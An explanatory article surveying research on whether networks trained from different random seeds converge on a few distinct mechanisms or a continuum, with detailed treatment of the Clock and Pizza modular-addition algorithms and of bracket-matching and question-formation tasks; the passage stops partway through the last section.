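# Do neural networks retrained with different seeds learn a few distinct mechanisms or a continuous range of them?

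## What it means for trained networks to differ continuously or in kind

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. A random seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, mainly the initial weights and the order of the examples. Retraining on the same data with a different seed produces a network with different weights but usually about the same test score. Sometimes the new network also reaches its answers by a different internal computation, or mechanism. For many tasks, it is unclear whether the mechanisms found across seeds fall into a few distinct kinds or vary continuously.

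Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small networks to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid, using training strings for which two different rules give the same labels. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing as opening parentheses. Under the nesting rule, the parentheses must also pair up in the right order. Every network scored at least 99% on in-distribution data, meaning new strings of the same sort as the training strings. They then tested the networks on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, inputs that differ from the training data in a way that can reveal which rule a network follows. These were strings such as `)(()`, which have equal numbers of each symbol in an improper order. One group of networks accepted nearly all of them and another mostly rejected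 them, a difference that the in-distribution scores had not revealed.

The seed explains only part of the split, because the 270 networks also differed in depth and other settings, with 15 networks per combination. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, and the seed partly determined which.

Differences like this matter for understanding networks from the inside because researchers usually work out a circuit, the set of components that carries out a mechanism, in a single trained model. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that a circuit found in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, typically goes unchecked in models trained from other seeds. If a task has only a few mechanisms, this problem is manageable, because training enough networks will probably reveal each of them. Fourteen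 networks give a better than 95% chance of including a mechanism that appears in one seed out of five, and 59 networks give the same chance for one that appears in one seed out of twenty. If the mechanisms form a continuum, a circuit found in one model is one point in a range, and further models show how wide the range is without ever completing a catalog. In practice, a developer who has checked how a model handles unusual inputs, and then retrains it with a new seed, can rely on the old checks only if the new model works in much the same way.

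### The universality hypothesis

The hope that a few models might stand for all of them is called universality. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* as the last of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activity that responds to some recognizable property of the input. One of their main examples was the curve detector, a neuron in an image network that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. They had seen curve detectors in four networks with different architectures, but acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal.

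Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over and others do not.

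Evidence since then has not settled the matter. In vision, *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* offers a more systematic comparison than the 2020 anecdotes. For pairs of large models, a few hundred shared features were enough to reproduce 89–98% of the accuracy of the full circuits. The models therefore have much in common, though each may also have mechanisms of its own. For language models, *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* treats it as still unclear whether circuits carry over between model families and sizes. Small networks that do modular arithmetic had seemed to learn two unrelated circuits for the same sum, but Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that these networks share one algorithm.

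Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues roughly that if findings can carry over between models at all, they should carry over between models that differ as little as possible. Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds ought to be the easiest case. But judging whether a finding carries over requires some idea of what it would mean for two networks to be the same.

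### Weights, behavior and mechanism

Networks trained from different seeds can differ in their weights, mechanism and behavior. Identical weights guarantee an identical mechanism, and a mechanism that is identical down to its numerical details guarantees identical behavior. But networks with the same behavior can have different mechanisms, and networks with the same mechanism can have different weights.

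A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show why different weights can mean nothing. Let it compute

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x),

where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The numbers w₁ and w₂ are the neurons' incoming weights, and a₁ and a₂ determine how much each neuron adds to the output. Set w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1. One neuron then passes on positive inputs, the other turns negative inputs positive, and f(x) is the absolute value |x|. Now swap the neurons, so that w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. The list of weights has changed from (1, −1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1, 1), but the function is still |x|, computed in the same way. This is permutation symmetry: the order of the neurons in a layer changes the weights without changing what the network computes.

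A layer of n neurons has n! equivalent orderings, and a deeper network has the product of these numbers over its hidden layers. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces this count to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A single layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ orderings. ReLU networks also have a continuous form of this redundancy, since multiplying w₁ by any positive factor and dividing a₁ by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. A population of networks can therefore fill a continuous range of weights while every member uses the same mechanism.

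Behavior is easier to compare, but networks with similar test scores can still behave differently. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories reached average accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5% but gave different answers on 2.7% of examples. Each network was wrong on about 1.5% of examples, so the two must have made most of their mistakes on different ones. Even networks that agreed on a whole test set could still disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, as the parentheses networks show.

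Mechanism is the hardest of the three to define, and knowing the parts of a network helps. Most of the language models whose circuits researchers study are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which each layer updates. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, in shares that add up to 1, and brings in information from each position in proportion to its share. A previous-token head gives most of its attention to the token just before. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then works on each token separately, passing its numbers through hidden neurons like the two above, but with thousands of them in a large model, and adding the result back. Heads, like neurons, come in an arbitrary order,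 so the third head in one model has no particular connection to the third head in another.

To find out which parts of a network matter for a behavior, researchers often use patching. They run the network on two inputs, say a valid string of parentheses and an invalid one, and copy one head's output from the valid run into the invalid run. If the network's answer switches to "valid", that head carries information the answer depends on. If the answer stays the same, the head may play no role, or another part may be doing the same job as a backup. Researchers can also copy values between two models, but they first have to work out which parts correspond.

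Comparing activity inside two networks is less reliable. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer, using a standard measure of which inputs produce similar patterns of activity. They showed that two networks can compute exactly the same function and yet look almost unrelated on this measure, because a wide network can contain strongly active neurons whose effects on the output cancel or vanish. Under certain conditions, this mismatch disappears if one picks the version of each network with the smallest weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, pushes networks toward that version but doesn't guarantee that a given training run reaches it.

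Networks can become more alike at one level while becoming less alike at another. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, 50 per task, from different initial weights. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. The researchers measured how much the networks differed in their out-of-distribution errors, in how their internal state evolved, and in their weights after reordering neurons to match as closely as possible. When they made a task harder by adding input and output channels, the internal dynamics became more alike while the weights moved further apart. Whether the harder task made networks more diverse therefore depends on which of the two we compare.

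Even at the level of mechanism, "the same circuit" is ambiguous. Trott distinguishes five senses. Two circuits might do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. In nine seeds of the smallest Pythia language model, previous-token heads formed at about the same time in training but were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Whether those seeds share a mechanism depends on whether depth counts as part of it. For most purposes it probably should not, but the researcher makes that choice before any data come in.

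### Which solutions exist, and which ones training reaches

Which weight settings would solve a task is a different question from which ones training reaches, and how often, though people often confuse the two. The settings that solve the task could form a continuum even if the ones training reaches do not.

On the straight line between the two versions of the |x| network, the halfway point has w₁ = w₂ = 0 and outputs zero for every input. The loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are, rises on the way there, and researchers call such a rise a loss barrier. Adding a third neuron with a₃ = 0 makes it possible to avoid this barrier. Its incoming weight doesn't affect the output, so w₃ can move to 1 to match w₁. Then a₁ can fall from 1 to 0 while a₃ rises from 0 to 1 at the same rate, which keeps the output at |x|. With a₁ = 0, w₁ can move to −1 without affecting the output. The second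 neuron's outgoing weight can then be transferred to the first in the same way, which lets w₂ move to 1 and receive the third neuron's outgoing weight. The original pair has now changed places, and the output has stayed at |x| throughout. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) describes valleys of equal loss that connect reordered copies of a solution in deep networks.

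A similar construction works for networks with different mechanisms. If one network has enough idle neurons, they can hold a complete copy of another network, with its output switched off at first. Then the first mechanism can fade out while the second fades in. Partway through, the output is a weighted average of the two networks' outputs, and for the usual loss functions the loss of this average is no higher than the same weighted average of the two losses. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, state the general result: given enough spare parameters, a path of low loss connects any two solutions, even when they rely on entirely different properties of the input. (The "mode" in that title means a low-loss solution. In what follows, a mode is a peak in a distribution over seeds.)

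Lubana and colleagues also looked for such paths in practice. They trained one image network on pictures in which the position of a small box indicated the correct label, and another on the same pictures without the boxes. The first network relied on the box, and the second ignored it. The researchers found no straight path of low loss between the two, even after reordering neurons, but they could find curved ones. These networks differed in their training data and not just their seed, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how networks vary across seeds. It is still a useful illustration, because the researchers had to search for the curved paths by optimizing a point in the middle, while ordinary training had produced the networks at the ends.

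Intermediate solutions may exist in every proportion and still be very rare among trained networks. If 490 out of 1,000 seeds end with one mechanism, 490 with another, and 20 somewhere between, the population has two modes, however many good solutions lie along the path between them. Conversely, solutions with no path between them could be so numerous and closely spaced that a plot of trained networks looks continuous. The architecture and the task determine which solutions exist, but how often networks reach each one also depends on the details of training. For example, Li and colleagues found that weight decay changed how often networks learned each parentheses rule, and that the direction of the change depended on depth.

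### Four pictures of a population

Suppose someone trains several hundred networks that differ only in seed and measures a descriptor for each, which is a number meant to indicate which mechanism the network uses. One example is the share of out-of-order parentheses that a network rejects. The results could turn out in at least four ways.

The simplest case is one mechanism with small variation, which would show up as a single narrow peak. The four seeds in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) come close to this. Maps of how each model's components respond to different kinds of tokens had the same large-scale layout in all four, including a protrusion called the "spacing fin". The most obvious difference was that some tokens broke away from the main body as the fin developed in only two of the seeds. Four networks are too few to tell whether this is a minor variation or the first sign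 of two kinds.

A second possibility is that trained networks cluster around a few modes, with few networks between them. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron networks on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and found six distinct solutions in two families. An older study, *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), found something similar on a larger scale. Networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, and when the researchers reduced each network's dynamics to a simple graph, only a handful of graphs appeared. Because graphs are discrete, sorting networks by their graphs always produces classes and hides gradual differences within each class.

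In a continuum, the descriptor fills a wide range without separate peaks. For example, a model might retrieve a fact partly through its attention heads and partly through its MLP layers, with the heads' share falling anywhere between 10% and 90% depending on the seed. Large differences between networks are not enough to show a continuum. Huang and colleagues summarize the variety of internal dynamics by the average distance between pairs of networks, which can be the same for two tight clusters as for an even spread.

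Finally, a network may be a hybrid that combines two or more mechanisms for the same behavior. Li and colleagues found that, among the parentheses networks with attention heads sensitive to nesting, most had one of two types of head and 8% had both. If two mechanisms can combine in any proportion, networks can vary continuously even though they use only a few distinct mechanisms. A single descriptor may not distinguish an even mixture of two mechanisms from a third mechanism with a middling score, so it is safer to measure each mechanism separately.

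The descriptor can create or hide modes. A network that labels strings has to output "valid" or "invalid", and a slight internal preference for one rule may make it label nearly every out-of-distribution string by that rule. Accuracy would then cluster near 0% and 100% even if the underlying preference varied smoothly across seeds.

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced the dip test, the usual statistical tool for finding separate peaks. The test plots a curve showing, for each value, the fraction of the sample at or below it. It then finds the single-peaked distribution whose curve stays closest to the sample's. The dip is the largest gap between the two curves. To judge whether a dip is large, researchers compare it with the dips in random samples of the same size from a uniform (flat) distribution. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution because,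 in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution that is hardest to tell apart from one with several peaks.

A large dip is therefore good evidence for separate modes, but a small one is much weaker evidence against them. In an example from Maechler's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, the documentation for a common software version, the test usually fails to detect two groups of 50 values whose centers are three standard deviations apart. Many studies of seeds have fewer than 100 networks, so they could easily miss two overlapping mechanisms. The test also cannot distinguish a narrow peak from a broad continuum, because neither has a dip.

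An alternative is to fit the data with one bell curve, then with two, and keep whichever fits better after a penalty for complexity. This tends to err in the other direction, finding two kinds where there is only one. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a study of the sizes of animal ornaments, explains that two bell curves will generally fit a single group better than one if the group's distribution is lopsided.

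## Modular addition: two algorithms, or one family seen two ways

In addition modulo 59, whole numbers wrap around after 58, much as hours wrap around after 12. For example, 40 + 30 is 70, which is 11 more than 59, so the answer is 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 questions, and a small network trained on 80% of them can answer the rest perfectly. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks reach this perfect score by at least two different algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. This looked like a clear counterexample to universality until two papers in 2025 argued that the networks all belong to one family.

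### Two ways to add on a circle

A trained network represents each number by a vector called an embedding. Both algorithms rely on embeddings that, viewed from the right direction, place the numbers on a circle, with the number a at

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the frequency of the circle. Consecutive numbers are neighbors when k = 1, but when k = 17, going from a to a + 1 moves 17/59 of the way around.

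The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. It uses the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

to find the point at angle w(a+b). It then compares this point with the point for each candidate answer c, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. This gives each candidate a raw score, or logit:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c)).

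The score is highest when c is the correct sum. The hard step for a network is multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information from one token by an attention weight that can depend on another token. Nanda and colleagues had earlier described this algorithm in a transformer with ordinary attention.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead:

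(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the center at half the summed angle. The network then has to double that angle. If t is the half angle, |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2t, and a similar expression, rotated by 45 degrees, approximates sin 2t. Absolute values are easy for a network to compute, as in the earlier two-neuron example. In one network that Zhong and colleagues took apart weight by weight, 44 hidden neurons did the doubling for a single circle, which made the approximation much better. The logits are then

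Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, and the second is the Clock's logit. The first factor doesn't change which candidate scores highest, but it shrinks all the scores when a and b are far apart on the circle. It appears as soon as the network adds the two embeddings, before any ReLU, so it affects any algorithm that begins by adding them.

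A sum on a 12-hour clock of radius 1, where each hour is 30 degrees, shows the difference. To add 10 and 5, the Clock algorithm adds 300 and 150 degrees to get 450, which is the same direction as 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the points for 10 and 5, which is at an angle of 225 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 450 degrees and the same answer, but the midpoint is only 0.26 from the center, so the scores are about a quarter as large. For 2 + 1, which also equals 3, the distance is 0.97. For 0 + 6, the two points are opposite each other, so the midpoint is the center and all candidates score zero.

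No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but for the most distant pairs the factor falls to 0.03. Using several circles reduces this problem. One of the Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues studied had main frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. If its two inputs differ by 26, the factor is 0.03 on the first circle, but 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two. The network's accuracy was 32.8% when the researchers kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept all three. It also had three weaker circles that worked best for the nearly opposite pairs, and with all six its accuracy was 100%.

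### Two measures of the difference

Zhong and colleagues introduced the two algorithms with a pair of one-layer transformers. One had standard attention and appeared to use Clock. In the other, they replaced attention with a constant, so that both inputs always counted equally. This network appeared to use Pizza. They defined two descriptors to classify many more networks automatically.

Gradient symmetricity measures whether the two inputs affect the output in the same way. For inputs (a, b) and a candidate answer c, it is the cosine similarity between the gradients of c's logit with respect to the embeddings E_a and E_b, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. Pizza adds the embeddings first, so a change to either has the same effect and the score is 1. In an ideal Clock, the similarity is cos(w(a−b)) on each circle, which averages to zero over all pairs. The constant-attention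 network scored 99.37% and the standard one 33.36%. The standard network is therefore clearly not a pure Pizza, but by this formula it is some way from a pure Clock too.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the correct answer. It is

q = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs),

where the spread is the standard deviation. In an ideal Pizza, the correct logit depends only on a − b, so it doesn't vary among pairs with the same difference, and q is 0. In an ideal Clock the correct logit is the same for every pair, which would make q zero divided by zero. Real networks always have some variation, and if it has nothing to do with a − b, then q is close to 1. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

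Both descriptors are continuous, so the classes depend on the choice of cutoff. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical distance irrelevance for Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for Clock, but use a cutoff of 0.6 to separate the two. A network that scores 0.5 could therefore be labelled Clock by the ranges and Pizza by the cutoff.

### What happens between the two designs

To see what lies between these examples, Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and standard attention in varying proportions, calling the share of standard attention the attention rate. In one set of runs, they drew this rate at random between 0 and 1 and kept the network's width at 128. In another, they also drew the width at random between 32 and 512.

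Most networks with circular embeddings looked like Pizza at low attention rates and like Clock at high ones. The boundary was almost a straight line in a plot of attention rate against width, and wider networks switched to Clock at higher attention rates. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the ordinary layers more than it strengthens attention, which makes Pizza easier to learn.

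The paper's introduction calls the transitions sharp, but its description of the results suggests a continuous change with hybrids. A hybrid could use Clock on some of its circles and Pizza on others. Most networks have only a few important circles, so there would be only a few such combinations, but the strength of each circle and the overall balance between the algorithms can vary smoothly.

None of this shows what the seed alone does, because each run had its own attention rate, and pooling different designs can create a spread, or peaks, that no single design would produce. A smaller experiment by Zhong and colleagues comes closer. They trained networks with standard attention and a width of 1,024, and "after several tries" got a clear Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. If the other tries used the same settings, the seed can determine how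 a network scores, but they do not say how often a try produced a Pizza.

The plots of Clock and Pizza also leave out most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues counted only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers as having circular embeddings, and 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and counted a network as circular if the first four directions were almost perfect waves. The embeddings of the other networks formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later work.

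*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) offers an explanation for the odd shapes. In a network with several frequencies, plotting two principal components with the same frequency against each other made a circle, and plotting two with different frequencies made a looping curve. The odd shapes could therefore come from plotting parts of two ordinary circles against each other.

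That accounts for many of the strange pictures, but probably not for the 34.31% by itself. The circularity score checks each component separately, so four perfect waves would pass even if they all had different frequencies. A network fails if any one component is not a clean wave. PCA may have blended two frequencies of about equal strength into that component, or the network may be doing something else. The share of non-circular networks is therefore not a reliable measure of how many use a third algorithm.

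### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out the same broader plan, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the theorem, a sum's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its value modulo 91. Each remainder narrows the answer to a small set, and the two sets have one number in common. For example, if the sum leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, the answer must be 10.

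The exact method isn't available here because 59 is prime, but each circle can still narrow the answer to the correct number and its near neighbors on that circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. The correct answer has different neighbors at different frequencies, so adding the scores from several circles makes the correct answer stand out.

Using several frequencies greatly increases the correct answer's lead in the Clock formula. With a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the runner-up 0.994, a lead of only 0.006. With the frequencies 17, 3 and 44 at equal strength, the correct answer scores 3 and the runner-up, which is 20 away from it, scores 1.94, a lead of 1.06. McCracken and colleagues estimate that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Under one choice of their parameters,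 the estimate is the natural logarithm of the modulus, which is about 4 for a modulus of 59. They found that logarithmic curves also fit the number of frequencies in trained networks very well over a wide range of moduli.

The account depends on what they call simple neurons. Before the ReLU, a simple neuron has the value

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R),

a wave in the first input plus a wave of the same frequency in the second. The phases φ_L and φ_R determine where each wave peaks. McCracken and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and replaced the first-layer neurons with fitted simple neurons. Across a wide range of settings, the networks still answered every question correctly. Deeper layers of transformers were more complicated, and many neurons there also needed a wave in a + b.

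This is good evidence for a common plan, but at a coarser level than the distinction Zhong and colleagues drew. Two networks can both combine evidence from several circles while one multiplies and the other averages. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this, describing an abstract algorithm as a template that very different Pizza and Clock circuits might fill in.

### The disc and the torus

In a follow-up paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are the same. They took all the first-layer neurons with one frequency and studied the shape their joint activity makes as a and b run through all possible values. They proved that, for simple neurons, this shape depends on the phases.

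Suppose first that each neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs. The angle-sum identity turns its value into

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ.

Every neuron uses the same two brackets, but neurons with different phases weight them differently. Their activity therefore contains just two independent numbers, the coordinates of E_a + E_b, however many neurons there are. These coordinates are twice those of the Pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc.

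If the two phases are independent, the four terms cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb no longer combine, and the activity spans four dimensions. It encodes two separate angles, one for each input, so it lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

The disc is a projection of the torus. A point on the torus has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb), and adding the first to the third and the second to the fourth gives the point on the disc. The sum of two points on a circle determines the two points, unless they are exactly opposite, in which case the sum is always zero. The sum doesn't show which point came first, but order doesn't matter for addition. Nearly opposite pairs land near the center of the disc, where the network's signal is very weak.

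The Clock's representation is neither of these shapes. Its two numbers, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), contain products of the inputs, so they cannot equal the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. To test for these shapes, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and applied PCA to the neurons of one frequency in each. In both networks the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and both plots showed a disc. A network that joined the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them gave a torus, with about 25% of the variance in each of four components.

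### Does the difference disappear?

The PCA result is evidence against the original description of the Clock network. If attention multiplied the inputs and passed on the point at the summed angle, PCA of the neurons that receive its output should not have shown a disc. The result suggests that both networks prepare their inputs in nearly the same way.

The two networks' outputs still differ. Distance irrelevance is 0.85 for the standard-attention network and 0.17 for the constant-attention one. When Zhong and colleagues left each network only one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while the standard network's did not depend on a − b. So the standard network's high distance irrelevance does not come just from several circles evening out the Pizza factor.

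The remaining 1% of variance may be the explanation, because PCA measures how much neurons vary, not how much they affect the answer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that in networks with standard attention, a few neurons combine a simple wave with a wave in a + b, which is what a Clock would compute. They conclude that attention acts as a weak extra source of nonlinearity. The output of attention also reaches the final layer without passing through these neurons. Patching could show whether either route accounts for the standard network's answers.

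There is a second way to get Clock-like outputs, and it needs no multiplication by attention. Take a simple neuron, pass it through a ReLU, and let its outgoing weight for answer c be cos(wc + φ_L + φ_R). Write Δ for the mismatch φ_L − φ_R. If the phases are otherwise spread evenly around the circle, the total contribution of many such neurons is proportional to

|cos((w(a−b) + Δ)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

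When Δ is zero for all neurons, this is exactly the Pizza's logit. When Δ takes all values equally often, the first factor averages to a constant that doesn't depend on a or b, which leaves the Clock's logit. So the same kind of neuron can produce both formulas.

The disc and the torus are two ends of a continuous range of possible networks, in the sense that intermediate mismatches give intermediate results. The ratio of the correct logit for two opposite inputs to the correct logit for two equal inputs is 0 with no mismatch, 0.41 if the mismatches are spread evenly between −90 and 90 degrees, and 1 if they cover the full circle. Across the same three cases, the share of variance in the first two principal components falls from 100% to 82% to 50%. The original Clock network is not an example of the second route, though, because its share is above 99%, which implies a typical mismatch below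 about 12 degrees.

Two papers support the ends of this range. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that add their inputs before the first layer, which forces the two phases to be equal. After training, each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, as the formula requires, and the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle. At the other end, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent phases gives the correct sum with probability approaching 1 as the network gets wider.

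*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of Clock against Pizza. The researchers trained attention-free networks to add modulo 31, using concatenated inputs, and compared many training methods. In their main comparison, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and method, and it was above 0.97 for the rest. They concluded that none of the networks used Pizza. They also showed that a good fit to the Clock formula would not have been enough to rule Pizza out, because the Clock formula explained 81% of the variance even in artificial logits made with the Pizza formula.

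The torus account predicts this for networks that join their inputs, so the result does not favor Clock over the torus. It suggests that the seed makes almost no difference to this descriptor within this one design, although most methods had only three seeds. The networks differed in other respects. Under the standard training method, the full sets of logits from two seeds had a correlation of only 0.45.

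The seed seems to matter more with standard attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most strongly. By this measure the two transformer designs were very similar. The distance between their distributions was 0.03, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.29 between plain networks that added their inputs and ones that joined them. The older descriptors gave mixed results. The two transformer designs were 0.21 apart for distance irrelevance, compared with 1.25 for the plain networks, but 0.78 apart for gradient symmetricity, compared with 1.35. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call these distances small, but 0.78 is more than half the largest distance they found.

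They also report that the 703 standard-attention networks "span a wide range" on the older descriptors, from near one plain design to near the other. They attribute this range to how well a network's frequencies complement each other and how far its neurons get from equal phases. Because the networks shared their training settings, this is the best evidence in modular addition for a continuum across seeds. The range could still contain separate peaks, and a dip test on the 703 scores would be an easy way to check.

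The 2025 papers show that the two original networks do not have the separate first-layer representations that their names suggest. Networks trained on this task still differ in how strongly their answers depend on a − b, but the papers describe this as variation within one family. The question is then where in the family a network ended up, rather than which algorithm it learned.

### How many choices of frequency are there?

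The seed also affects which frequencies a network uses, and here the alternatives are separate by nature, because a frequency is a whole number. For a modulus of 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, since k and 59 − k give the same circle traced in opposite directions. If a network uses three of them, the number of possible sets is

(29 × 28 × 27) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 3,654.

Many of these sets differ only in how the numbers are labeled. Suppose we replace every number x with 20x modulo 59. Each number still has its own label, and sums still work because 20a + 20b = 20(a + b), but the frequencies change. The set 3, 17 and 44 becomes 1, 14 and 5, after we replace any frequency k above 29 with its equivalent, 59 − k. A network with the first set does to the relabeled numbers what a network with the second set does to the original ones.

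The relabelings act on the frequencies in 29 different ways, including leaving them all unchanged. Each of the other 28 changes every set of three frequencies, because 29 is prime and 3 is not a multiple of it. The 3,654 sets therefore fall into groups of exactly 29, which gives 3,654 / 29 = 126 groups.

These groups differ in how far the correct answer leads the runner-up. With frequencies 1, 5 and 14, the lead is 1.06, as it was with 3, 17 and 44. With 1, 2 and 3, it is only 0.08, because numbers next to the correct answer are close to it on all three circles. A network using 1, 2 and 3 would need much larger weights to reach the same confidence.

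Networks don't learn all sets equally often. In 100,000 seeds each for addition modulo 89 and modulo 91, McCracken and colleagues found that every individual frequency was about equally common. For a prime modulus this follows from symmetry, because random initial weights and a random choice of training examples favor no particular labeling. For the same reason, all 29 sets within a group should be equally likely. Some groups can still be more likely than others, and the modulo 91 seeds suggest that they are, since networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to also use 1 or 4. If the same holds for 59, networks should tend to use the 26 groups in which one frequency is double another less often.

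He and colleagues explain how the seed determines this choice. At the start of training, each neuron contains a random mixture of all frequencies. Each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its initial strength and on how well its input and output phases already match. The frequency with the best combination of the two grows exponentially faster than the others and eventually dominates the neuron. Small, continuous differences in the initial weights therefore determine which whole-number frequency the neuron ends up with.

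Whether different seeds produce different sets of frequencies depends on the network's design. The networks trained by He and colleagues had a separate input for each number instead of a learned embedding. With 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, the neurons together covered all 11 frequencies, so every seed ended up with the same set. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, and the set varies from seed to seed only in these networks. A population of such networks would have dozens of distinct kinds, rather than a few modes or a continuum, and within each kind the phases and strengths of the circles could still vary continuously.

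## Bracket matching and question formation: separate rules, varied circuits

Networks that score perfectly on modular addition all give the same answers, so they can differ only in how they compute them. In bracket matching and question formation, networks can also differ in which rule they learn, because researchers choose training data that fits two different rules. The researchers then test the networks on inputs where the rules disagree.

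### Training data that fits two rules

In the parentheses task described earlier, Li and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols. Every invalid training string, such as `()))`, has unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so it breaks both the counting rule and the nesting rule. The OOD test strings, such as `())(`, break only the nesting rule. OOD accuracy is the share of these that a network rejects. A network that always applies the counting rule scores 0%, and one that always applies the nesting rule scores 100%.

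One way to check nesting is to track the depth, which is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. In `())(` the depth goes 1, 0, −1, 0. It ends at zero, which satisfies the counting rule, but the third symbol is a closing parenthesis with no earlier opening one to match. Li and colleagues call any position with a negative depth a violation.

A range of rules between counting and nesting also fits the training data. For example, a network could require equal counts and check for nesting violations only in the first few symbols, and it would still label every training string correctly. For strings of 20 symbols, checking only the first symbol would reject 55% of the OOD strings, checking the first three 69%, and checking the first five 77%.

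In question formation, a network turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same result for this example and for every other question in the training data. They give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" OOD accuracy is the share of sentences of this second kind for which the network puts the correct auxiliary first. It is 100% for the hierarchical rule, 0% for the linear rule, and about 25% for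 guessing among the four auxiliaries.

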